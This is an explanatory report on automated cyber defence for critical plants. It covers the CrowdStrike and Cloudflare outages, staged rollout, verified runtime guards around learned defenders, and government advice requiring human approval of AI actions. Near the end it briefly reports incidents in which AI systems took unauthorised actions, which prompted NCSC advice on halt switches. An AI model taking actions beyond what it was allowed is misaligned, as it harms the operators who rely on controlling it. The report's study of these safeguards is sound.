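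The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data. Engineers had defined 21 fields for the new detection rules, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look for the missing one.

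On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. That value did not exist, so the sensor read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows machines. TechTarget reported that the crashes halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

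Several checks should have caught the mistake. The software that built the sensor did not compare the two numbers. Developers ran 12 automated test cases, but these, like the first rules they released, all used a wildcard in the last field. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the new rules in July, but it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list.

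CrowdStrike also trusted the new rules partly because four earlier ones, released since March, had caused no trouble. Four successes are weak evidence, since the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still 53 percent. Even 4,000 successes would not have helped if every rule had used the wildcard, because none would have tested the part that failed. Here the same-distribution assumption failed without an attacker.

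Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had already crashed. Staff had to fix each computer by hand unless they could automate the process, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. The number of Windows sensors online was more than 97 percent of the previous week's level by 24 July, and about 99 percent of the level before the update by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These figures include sensors on computers that never crashed, so the recovery rate among crashed computers must have been lower.

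CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks and now tests every field with specific values. It also tests each new rule in the sensor's own interpreter before release. The most important change was in how it distributes rules. Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules went to everyone at once because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data rather than code. New rules now go to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

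### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many of the world's websites and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management service uses a machine-learned model to score how likely it is that a person, rather than a program, sent each request. Websites can use the score to block requests automatically. The model reads a file that lists the traits, or features, it should consider. Cloudflare generates a new version of the file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network to keep up with attackers.

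The outage started with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made a second set of tables visible to the query that builds the feature file, so the query listed many features more than once. The model normally uses about 60 features, and the software that runs it has a limit of 200, which the new file exceeded. The software detected this but had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and caused the traffic-handling program to crash too, as Cloudflare (2025) describes in its post-mortem.

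Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. The engineers took about two more hours to identify the file as the cause. Only some parts of the database cluster had received the permission change, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. This made the engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. At 14:30 the engineers distributed an older, working version of the file, and by 17:06 all services were back to normal.

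The feature file had apparently escaped close inspection because Cloudflare had produced it itself. Afterwards, the company promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network.

Neither outage began with a wrong judgement about an attack, and a test of detection accuracy would not have revealed either fault. The Cloudflare fault did cause false actions, however. Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic-handling program, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero because requests were not being scored properly. Websites that blocked suspected bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors.

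Both cases also show the limits of an undo function. Many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed. The company's security controls also slowed its engineers, according to Cloudflare (2025). A plant that relies on reversing false actions should check that its staff can still reverse them if the defender crashes or disables their accounts.

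### Why the average hides a catastrophe

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many protected machines fail together. If each of 8.5 million machines has a one in a million chance of crashing on any given day because of its security software, an average of 8.5 machines crash a day.

If the crashes are independent, between 3 and 15 occur on nearly every day, and 30 or more would occur on a single day about once in 300,000 years. If each machine takes 15 minutes to repair, customers spend a combined total of about two hours a day on repairs, and hardly anyone notices.

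Now suppose that the machines can only crash together. On one day in a million, all 8.5 million crash, and on every other day none do. The average is still 8.5 crashes a day, but the repairs now take more than 2 million hours of work, all needed at once. Backup computers fail too if they run the same software. Per-machine reliability and per-decision accuracy cannot distinguish these two situations, because both are averages that don't measure whether errors happen together.

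The number of machines can also make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If 8.5 million machines run for a year without a crash, the vendor can claim 3.1 billion machine-days of safe operation. If those machine-days are treated as independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the crash rate is about one per billion machine-days. But if every machine receives the same update each day, and a bad update crashes all of them, the year contains only 365 independent trials. The upper bound on the chance of a worldwide crash is then about 0.8 percent per day, or roughly one crash every four months. The true risk is probably much lower, but one year without a crash is too little data to prove that.

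To show that fewer than one update in 10,000 causes such a crash, a vendor would need about 30,000 consecutive updates without a crash, which would take 82 years at one update a day. Adding customers increases the damage from a bad update without shortening the time needed.

### Staged rollout and what it costs

Vendors can limit the damage by sending each update to a small group of machines first. The vendor then sends the update to a larger group if those machines keep working, and withdraws it if they don't. A first group of 1 percent would have limited CrowdStrike's faulty rule to about 85,000 of the 8.5 million machines, if the company had noticed the crashes before sending the rule to more machines.

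The drawback of staging is that most machines get new protection later. Suppose an update goes to 1 percent of 8.5 million machines immediately, to another 9 percent after an hour and to the rest after six hours. The average machine waits five and a half hours. If one update in 10,000 would crash every machine that receives it, sending updates to all machines at once causes an average of 850 crashes per update, and staging reduces this to 8.5. But if a new attack compromises one unprotected machine in a million each hour, the delay leads to about 47 extra compromises per update.

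With these invented numbers, staging is worthwhile unless a compromise does more than 18 times as much harm as a crash. If the attack spreads ten times as fast, the limit falls to 1.8. Ransomware on an office network could easily exceed either limit. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of staging, because it treats 8.5 million simultaneous crashes as no worse than the same number spread over years. Still, a vendor has reason to hurry when attackers are already exploiting a new weakness. Most updates are less urgent and can go out slowly.

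Cloudflare said in its November post-mortem that it was critical to distribute the feature file quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly. But a month later, in its plan for preventing further outages, it called near-instant changes useful but rarely necessary.

A second outage had happened in between, on 5 December 2025, as Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a serious weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. It rolled out the main change gradually. But an internal testing tool could not handle that change, so engineers switched the tool off through a different system, which had no gradual rollout and reached every server within seconds. This triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, the network failed to serve customers who account for 28 percent of its web traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025).

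In another case, a change did less damage because it happened gradually, although nobody had planned this as a safety measure. On 20 February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up program that should have removed a few blocks of customers' internet addresses began removing all of them. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the program worked step by step and had removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that pace, removing them all would have taken more than three hours. Full recovery took just over six hours. The program was part of Cloudflare's effort to make changes safer. Tuber and Trumic describe plans for a circuit breaker that would halt any change that happens too fast or too broadly. An automated defender could have a similar limit, such as a maximum number of machines it may isolate in an hour.

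Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that it had finished the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic monitoring and rollback. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good version. If there is none, Bot Management lets traffic through without a score. For a website this is usually better than an outage, but an attacker who can break the detector can get past it. A water plant would probably make the same choice for software that could otherwise stop its pumps, and would have to count any time the software lets traffic through unchecked as time without protection.

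Staged rollout can miss faults that don't appear soon after installation. CrowdStrike had released the sensor version with the mismatched numbers in stages, months before the crash, and every group passed because no rule had yet used the 21st field. If the early groups are mostly office computers, they may also miss a fault that affects only the older Windows versions common in plants. A critical plant should therefore be in one of the last groups, and the vendor should include similar but less critical machines in an earlier one.

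The same method can catch false actions. Under its new process, CrowdStrike checks for crashes and for sudden rises in false detections. Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode to assess them before they can trigger any action, then deploys them gradually.

### Using more than one product

Another remedy is diversity: running different software on different machines so that one fault cannot stop them all. CrowdStrike's faulty rule did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so an organisation with a mixture of systems kept part of its network running, although this helped little if its essential programs ran only on Windows.

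Cloudflare's two outages in 2025 unintentionally tested the value of software diversity, because the company was moving customers from an older traffic-handling program to a new one written in a different programming language. In November, both programs failed after reading the same faulty file. The new program returned error pages, and the old one produced false bot scores. In December, a programming error caused only the older program to fail. Running separate programs gave some protection against a programming error, but much less against bad data that they shared.

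Suppose the water plant has two engineering workstations, and each security product has a one in 10,000 chance per day of crashing the machines it protects. If both workstations run the same product, the plant loses both about once every 27 years. If they run different products that fail independently, it loses one about every 14 years but both only once in 270,000 years. That last figure is far too optimistic, because a faulty Windows update could still crash both. But losing both is worse than the nuisance of losing one, because it may leave the engineers unable to correct a controller.

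But the plant then has to maintain two products, and staff have to learn how to reverse the false actions of each. The plant may also respond more slowly to new threats, because it is fully protected only after the slower vendor releases its update. An attacker may need to get past only one of the products. If each misses one attack in ten, independently of the other, an attacker who can try both workstations has a 19 percent chance of getting past at least one product.

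## Putting a verified guard around a learned defender

A runtime guard is a small, separately checked component that blocks or replaces a dangerous action, whichever program proposed it. Engineers can verify it far more thoroughly than a neural network or a language model. This means an operator could use a learned defender that nobody can fully verify, if someone can define the harm to prevent and calculate which actions could cause it. The guard does not make the defender better at recognising attacks.

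### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

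Commands to a physical plant are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Simplex checks something easier: whether the simple controller could still keep the plant safe after the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise a switch hands control to the simple controller. The switch can hand control back once the plant is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

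Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the simple backup controller can always keep the plant safe from there. Some safe states are not recoverable, because a plant takes time to respond. Suppose the water plant has a storage tank that overflows at 90 percent. The level can rise by at most 4 percentage points a minute, and the inlet valve takes a minute and a half to close. A backup that only closes the valve must start before the level reaches 84 percent. If the switch checks the level every 30 seconds, the water could rise another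 2 points between checks, so the switch should hand control to the backup at 82 percent.

### Compiling a rule into a filter on actions

A reinforcement learning policy chooses one action at a time, and a guard can check each choice without taking over completely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to generate such a guard, called a shield, from a formal rule.

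One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

An engineer first writes these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or what must happen next. Software turns them into an automaton, whose states record the relevant history, such as how long ago the valve moved. The engineer also supplies a rough model of the tank, including the range of possible flows.

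The software combines the two into a game in which the environment picks any flow the model allows and the controller picks an action. It then finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another of these states.

For the hot water tank, the game has 602 states, and the software produced a shield in less than a second. The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The software derived this limit, which is not written in the rule. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which would take 93 litres to a permissible 99 but 94 litres to the forbidden 100.

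A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if necessary. The second arrangement also works for a policy that was trained without a shield, so a plant could use it with a product it bought. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, which included a simulated car and a video game, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

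### How long the water plant can isolate a controller

Suppose the water plant also lets its defender disconnect the storage tank's controller from the network. The inlet valve is at another site, has no backup, and keeps its last setting until the controller is reconnected. If the tank is 60 percent full, it overflows after 15 minutes when the level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, and after 7.5 minutes when it is rising by 4.

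The guard should use the faster rate even if the level is now rising slowly. The rise depends on how much water the town is drawing, and demand may drop while the controller is offline. The guard also has to allow for errors in the level sensor and for the time needed to recover. It can permit an isolation lasting d minutes only if

d ≤ (90 − e − L)/r − t,

where L is the measured level, e the largest sensor error, r the fastest possible rise and t the time needed to reconnect the controller and close the valve. The table assumes an error of 1 point, a rise of 4 points a minute, one minute to reconnect and a minute and a half to close the valve.

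| Tank level | Time to overflow at 2 points a minute | Time to overflow at 4 points a minute | Longest isolation the guard permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 min | 12.5 min | 9.75 min |
| 60% | 15 min | 7.5 min | 4.75 min |
| 75% | 7.5 min | 3.75 min | 1 min |
| 80% | 5 min | 2.5 min | None |

The rule also handles repeated isolation requests. After 4.75 minutes of isolation with the tank filling at its fastest rate, the level has risen from 60 to 79 percent, and the guard blocks further isolation until the level falls. A similar check would keep the tank from running empty.

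A timer outside the defender has to end the isolation. If the defender had to send the reconnect command itself, a crash like CrowdStrike's could make a five-minute isolation last all night.

The guard will refuse many isolations that would have done no harm, because the worst case rarely happens. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same problem in Simplex systems, where switching conditions calculated in advance are quick to check but can be too cautious. Some designs do more of the checking during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. The water plant could replace the fixed 4 points a minute with a limit based on which pumps are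 running, but the guard would then depend on more data that an attacker might falsify.

### Novelty as a trigger for fallback

An ordinary computer network has no water level from which to calculate a safe limit. One alternative is to stop trusting the learned policy when the situation looks unfamiliar.

*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) builds a defender around a behaviour tree, a readable hierarchy of conditions and actions that the software works through at every step. Learned policies fill in some branches. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) adds a branch that can override the learned policies.

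A monitor was trained on 10,000 simulated CAGE 2 episodes of 100 steps for each of the two scripted attackers, or a million transitions per attacker. It learned which network states tend to follow each combination of state and action. If a new transition is too rare in the recorded data, the tree restores the affected machine from a clean copy.

The results depend heavily on how rare a transition must be for the monitor to flag it. When the monitor flagged only transitions it had never seen, it flagged 15 of 1,000 new episodes against the Meander attacker and 1 of 1,000 against B-line. When it also flagged transitions with a probability below 1 in 100,000, those numbers rose to 1,000 and 782. The researchers chose the first setting and tested no thresholds between the two.

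With that setting, the monitor detected an attacker's switch from Meander to B-line one step after it happened. After a restoration and a change of policy, the defender encountered at most two unfamiliar transitions per episode. Without the restoration, the network kept entering unfamiliar states even under the correct new policy.

Samaddar and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the method can assure safety. Their tree has a switch like Simplex's but no verified backup, because nobody has proved that restoring a machine is safe. Restoring the water plant's engineering workstation, for example, could interrupt a program download. Even against Meander, which was not new to the monitor, it flagged 15 episodes in 100,000 steps, which would mean at least 79 restorations a year at one step a minute. The episodes also contained constant attacks, so they do not show how often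 the monitor would react in normal operation.

Novelty is also an unreliable sign of danger. A planned shutdown may be unfamiliar but harmless, and the monitor cannot flag an attack that leaves no visible trace. Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, keep the same fallback in a later version of the defender and add a prediction of the attacker's last move. They trained the predictor on the attacker's true moves, which the simulator provides but a real network would not.

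New attack techniques can defeat a learned defender that had a perfect record. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) uses behaviour trees differently, to reward a simulated attacker for progress towards the operational server. The attacker can flood machines with traffic, use an exploit that the defender detects 10 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, or do both. The table shows the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the server when facing KEEP, a recent defender.

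| Attacker's new abilities | Learned attacker against the original defender | Same attacker after the defender retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthy exploit | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 63% | 0% |

The two scripted attackers never disrupted the server. They also failed completely against CardiffUni, the defender that won CAGE 2, but a learned attacker with no new abilities disrupted the server in 66 percent of steps. Retraining helped KEEP a lot, but the researchers tested it against the attacker it had just trained on, and a newly trained attacker might do better. The tank's isolation limit would not need retraining if the attacker changed, because it depends on pumps and valves rather than on the attacker's technique.

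### When the controller itself is under attack

Simplex was designed to handle accidental faults in the complex controller, but an attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness in both controllers. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) says most fault-tolerant designs assume such common-cause failures will not happen. The simple controller and the switch must also run in every control cycle, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that an operating system crash can stop them. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves the simple controller and the switch to separate hardware and monitors both the computer and the plant for unusual behaviour. A guard for a cyber defender needs the same separation, or an attacker who takes over the defender could disable the guard too.

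*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) goes further and assumes that an attacker can take full control of a controller's software whenever it is connected. The controller regularly restarts from a clean copy in read-only memory. After each restart, it stays disconnected while it calculates how long the plant could survive the worst possible commands. It then sets a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per restart, and reconnects. When the time is up, the timer forces another restart, which the attacker cannot prevent.

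They prove that the plant stays safe if the restart time meets three conditions:

1. The plant remains in a safe state until the restart is complete, even if the attacker controls it throughout.
2. The simple controller can then keep it in a safe state for a further fixed period.
3. By the end of that period, the plant is in a recoverable state.

For the storage tank, this is almost the same calculation as the isolation limit, since both give the time the plant can run without a trusted controller. With the same allowances, a tank at 60 percent needs a restart within 4.75 minutes. If a restart takes one minute and the level stays near 60 percent, the controller spends at least a sixth of its time restarting. If the tank is too full for any safe interval, the controller stays disconnected until it has lowered the level. Slower restarts also reduce the range of conditions in which the method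 works, according to *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018).

Abdi and colleagues demonstrated the design on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system. They expect it to reduce performance little in slow processes such as heating, but more in aircraft, which can become unstable quickly.

Another design, BFT++, restores the controller only after signs of an attack. It runs several differently built copies of the controller, so an exploit written for one should crash another, and the crash triggers a restoration from a backup. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) gives the worst case as two control cycles before the crash and two for the restoration. If each cycle took one second, the tank's level would rise by less than 0.3 points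 in those four seconds. But an attacker who logs in with a stolen password and uses the engineers' own software may not cause a crash, and then nothing would trigger the restoration.

### What the proof covers

The proof for a guard shows that an action it permits will not cause the defined harm, provided that the plant behaves as the model allows and the sensors are accurate. Under these conditions, a permitted isolation of the storage tank will not cause an overflow. An attacker could still cause an overflow through a connected controller while the defender does nothing, because the guard checks only isolations.

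The model can also become outdated. Suppose the plant installs a larger pump, which can raise the level by 6 points a minute, and nobody updates the guard. With the tank at 60 percent, the guard still permits 4.75 minutes of isolation, but the tank overflows after five minutes, before the controller has reconnected and closed the valve. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, and the shield then permits every action. This is reasonable in a proof about plants that match the model, but a real guard should raise an alarm and fall back to its most cautious setting.

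False sensor readings are the most serious gap when there is an attacker. Abdi and colleagues assume that the sensors report correctly, and their guarantee excludes sensor jamming. If an attacker freezes the tank's reading at 60 percent when the true level is 80, the guard permits 4.75 minutes of isolation, but the tank can overflow after 2.5 minutes. If the attacker instead makes the sensor report 85 percent, the guard refuses every isolation and the attacker stays connected.

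A second level sensor, wired directly to the guard, would make both tricks harder. The guard could also check whether changes in the level match the flow meter readings. If the two level readings differ, using the higher one protects against an overflow, but an attacker who can falsify only one sensor can still block isolations.

Each kind of harm needs its own rule. The overflow check does not prevent the defender from interrupting a program download or locking out an engineer, and those harms are harder to define using a few measurements.

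### When no action is safe

The main objection to guards is that in some attacks every available action is dangerous. Suppose the tank is at 85 percent when an attacker begins sending commands to its controller. Isolating the controller could cause an overflow, and so could leaving it connected. The same problem arises at the engineering workstation if an attacker is halfway through downloading a malicious program, because either stopping the download or letting it finish could leave the controller unusable. A guard that blocks isolation in these cases leaves the system exposed to the dangers of keeping the machine connected.

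Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a safe action always remains available if the plant starts in a state from which the controller can avoid harm. An attacker may already have pushed the plant out of those states, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

Engineers can make such situations rarer by limiting what each action does. When the tank is 75 percent full, a five-minute isolation is unsafe but a one-minute isolation is not. Software can easily reopen a blocked port, but wiping a server destroys data that staff may need. If the defender blocks only the workstation's connection to the tank's controller, the controller can still close the inlet valve, so the overflow limit no longer applies.

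The plant can also change the physical process. If an on-call engineer needs ten minutes to respond, the isolation would have to last ten minutes, which the guard permits only when the tank is no more than 39 percent full. Keeping the tank that low would give the engineer time but leave the town with less stored water. A float switch that closes the valve directly, without the network, would remove most of the risk of overflow at any water level.

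These measures help most against false actions, because no attacker is waiting for the isolation to end. During a real attack, a short isolation may delay the attacker by only a few minutes, and a narrow block may leave another route open. Time limits also don't help much in a process that becomes dangerous within seconds. The reply to the objection is therefore strong for a water tank but much weaker for equipment that must respond continuously, such as a controller that stabilises an aircraft.

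### How a guard changes the evidence required

Without a guard, the plant would need 30 years of normal operation with no harmful false action to support a limit of one such action every ten years. If a guard is added, a false isolation can cause an overflow only if the guard also fails.

Suppose the defender proposes 88 false isolations a year, the same rate as its earlier false actions, and the tank is too full for any isolation a tenth of the time. The guard then has to refuse about nine dangerous requests a year. To keep harmful isolations below one in ten years, it may fail to refuse no more than one in 88 of these requests. Testers can show this at 95 percent confidence with 263 simulated dangerous requests and no failures, which takes less than four and a half hours at one a minute. They could even test all 1,515 combinations of 101 whole-number tank levels and 15 whole-minute durations.

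A low failure rate is not enough against an attacker, who could keep provoking a request that the guard handles wrongly. A proof or an exhaustive test is better because it rules out any such request within the model. The remaining risk lies in the model, the sensors and the installation. As with relays, an engineer who enters one wrong setting, such as a maximum rise of 2 points a minute instead of 4, would defeat a guard whose logic is correct.

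The defender still has to be useful enough to justify installing it. If it stopped 29 staged attacks in a row, that would show with 95 percent confidence that it stops more than 90 percent of similar attacks. A SIL 3 claim would need 2,995 tests without a failure. Developers could also retrain the defender every few weeks without repeating the overflow argument, as long as the guard and the list of permitted actions stayed the same.

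This reduction applies only to harms that the guard covers. If the plant relies on the defender to stop an attacker from rewriting the dosing program, it needs supporting evidence from the defender's own tests or a separate chlorine shutdown. The guard can also increase the number of missed attacks. If it blocks isolation a tenth of the time because the tank is too full, even a perfect defender can isolate the controller in at most 90 percent of attacks that start at random times. An attacker who can read the tank's level can wait to attack until the tank is too full.

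## What governments allow AI to do alone in critical systems

Western cyber security agencies mostly advise operators of critical systems to have a person approve any AI action that could do serious harm. Their advice is voluntary and sets no failure rate below which an automated defender may act alone. European Union law is binding, but its strictest rules for AI probably do not apply to software used only for cyber security. The UK plans a national system of defensive AI agents that would change networks in real time. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has called for research into how to prove which defensive actions are safe to automate.

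### Advice for plants and utilities

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners including agencies from five other countries. The document mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators may also apply it to statistical models, which would include a Bayesian controller. In its announcement, NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and a co-author, listed keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions among the main recommendations.

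The agencies tell operators to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences a process, problems can escalate before operators notice. But they do not forbid such control, and they do not define "active control". Cutting off the water plant's engineering workstation moves no valve and changes no setting, so an operator could argue that it is not active control. But it can leave a controller with half a program, so a cautious operator would treat it as active control. The agencies list "autonomous defense" of OT and IT as an example of AI use, but they place it in the business network, well away from the controllers.

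They also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network to a separate AI system that has no permanent access back into the network. This works for a detector, but a defender that isolates machines must be able to send commands into the network. The water plant could limit that access by configuring the switch to accept only one command from the defender, which closes the workstation's port.

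Operators should also set thresholds at which they return from AI to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies leave the numbers to the operator. Harmful false actions are too rare to serve as a trigger, but the water plant could count all false cuts. It expects 88 a year, or about 1.7 a week. Suppose it switches the defender off after six in one week. If false cuts occur independently, the plant will switch it off needlessly about once every two and a half years, and will have an 85 percent chance of noticing a fivefold increase in false cuts within a week. However, an attacker who can provoke six false cuts could also get the defender switched off. The plant therefore needs a simple fallback, such as the fixed rule against night-time downloads without a work order.

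The agencies' advice on language models is firmer. Because these models can produce plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". This leaves open whether isolating a workstation is a safety decision or a security decision that could affect safety. The operator of a plant with a runtime guard could argue that the guard makes the safety decision and the language model only proposes an action. That argument is reasonable for an overflowing tank but not for an interrupted program download, because the guard does not check for that.

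None of this sets a reliability target. The agencies advise operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives, a comparison similar to Axelsson's. They do not say what ratio is acceptable. In a fictional example about maintaining a generator, they set a goal of 25 percent less downtime but ask only that erroneous alarms be "rare". IEC 61508, by contrast, gives a range of failure probabilities for each safety level.

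The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly designed for IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. A single target for the rate of false actions would also be hard to choose, because the tolerable rate depends on what each action can damage. But without any target, two plants could follow the same advice and reach opposite decisions about the same defender.

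### Which actions need approval

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD's ACSC wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is stricter. It concerns AI agents in IT networks, mainly those built on language models. The agencies advise organisations to use these agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A person should approve every high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. To help decide this, organisations should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

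*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) applies similar rules to defensive software. The agency recommends requiring human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Many defensive actions fit both descriptions. For example, closing one switch port changes the network's state, but it is narrow, and software can reverse it in a second. The table shows one way to apply these criteria to the water plant.

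| Action | What reversing it restores | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Add evidence to an alert | Nothing to restore | Automate |
| Block one outside web address | Everything, if no essential service uses it | Approve in advance |
| Disable an engineer's account | Access, but not the time lost | Ask a person |
| Cut off the engineering workstation | The connection, but not an interrupted download | Ask a person, unless no download is running |
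| Wipe and restore a server | Nothing that was missing from the backup | Ask a person |

The workstation's row depends on whether a download is running, which software can check if the switch or controller reports it. The plant could then approve the cut in advance for all other times. But an attacker's download would also trigger a request for approval, when the plant has the least time to answer it.

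Some general advice for AI agents works poorly for cyber-defence. In *Careful adoption*, the agencies recommend that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This does little harm if the agent is processing a purchase order, but stopping during a cyberattack lets the attack continue. The agencies also suggest having several agents jointly approve moderately risky actions. This would help much less if the agents used the same language model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

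In its advice on buying these products, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that vendors' claims, demonstrations and limited tests do not show that a tool will work well in a real environment. It tells buyers to ask for figures from operational use, including false positives and false negatives, and to test the tool on their own network first. Microsoft and Darktrace do not publish enough figures to meet this request, although a large customer might get more privately.

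The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then apply stronger controls the more freely it acts. The NCSC also wants a named person to be responsible for each agent's operation and able to halt it immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If an agent defends a plant, its halt switch needs as much protection as the agent itself, because an attacker who reaches the switch can turn off the plant's response.

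### Proving that a "low-risk" action is low-risk

In *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 NCSC piece on automated defence, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers mostly face technical problems, such as finding an exploit, while defenders face political ones. Defenders have to persuade the people who run a system that an action will not break it, whereas attackers can try an action and see whether it works.

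Chismon proposes a framework for estimating how risky defensive actions are and finding the least risky ones to automate. These are often tasks that advise a person without changing a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He also says researchers need to find ways to prove deterministically that "low-risk" actions really are low-risk. A deterministic proof would show that an action cannot cause a given harm, rather than estimate how often it does.

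He gives two examples of what such research might achieve. AI might analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect to a system. A defender could then block all other routes without cutting off any clients. Or AI might examine a program's code and identify every network call the program could make.

Logs alone are unlikely to provide that proof. Suppose the supplier of the water plant's chlorine controller connects about once a year, when the controller develops a fault. The chance that 90 days of logs contain no such connection is e^(−90/365), or about 78 percent. For three years of logs, the chance is still 5 percent. A defender that blocked every unrecorded route might lock the supplier out during a fault. Interviews with engineers and a list of maintenance contracts would probably reveal more than another year of logs.

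Analysing the code is more promising because it can cover calls that the program has not yet made. No method can work out the exact behaviour of every possible program, but an analysis can err on the safe side by including some calls that never happen. The defender would then leave a few unnecessary routes open, which is usually better than closing one that the plant needs. The defender would still need to know which programs the plant runs and how engineers have configured them. Some programs read network addresses from a settings file, so anyone who edits the file can change where those programs connect.

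If this approach worked, a valid proof could replace the 2,995 harmless uses needed to support a claim that at most one use in 1,000 is harmful. But Chismon uses "low-risk" to refer to the risk of damage to the organisation's own systems. A block that causes no such damage may still fail to stop the attacker, so the operator also has to measure missed attacks.

### The UK's planned Cyber Shield

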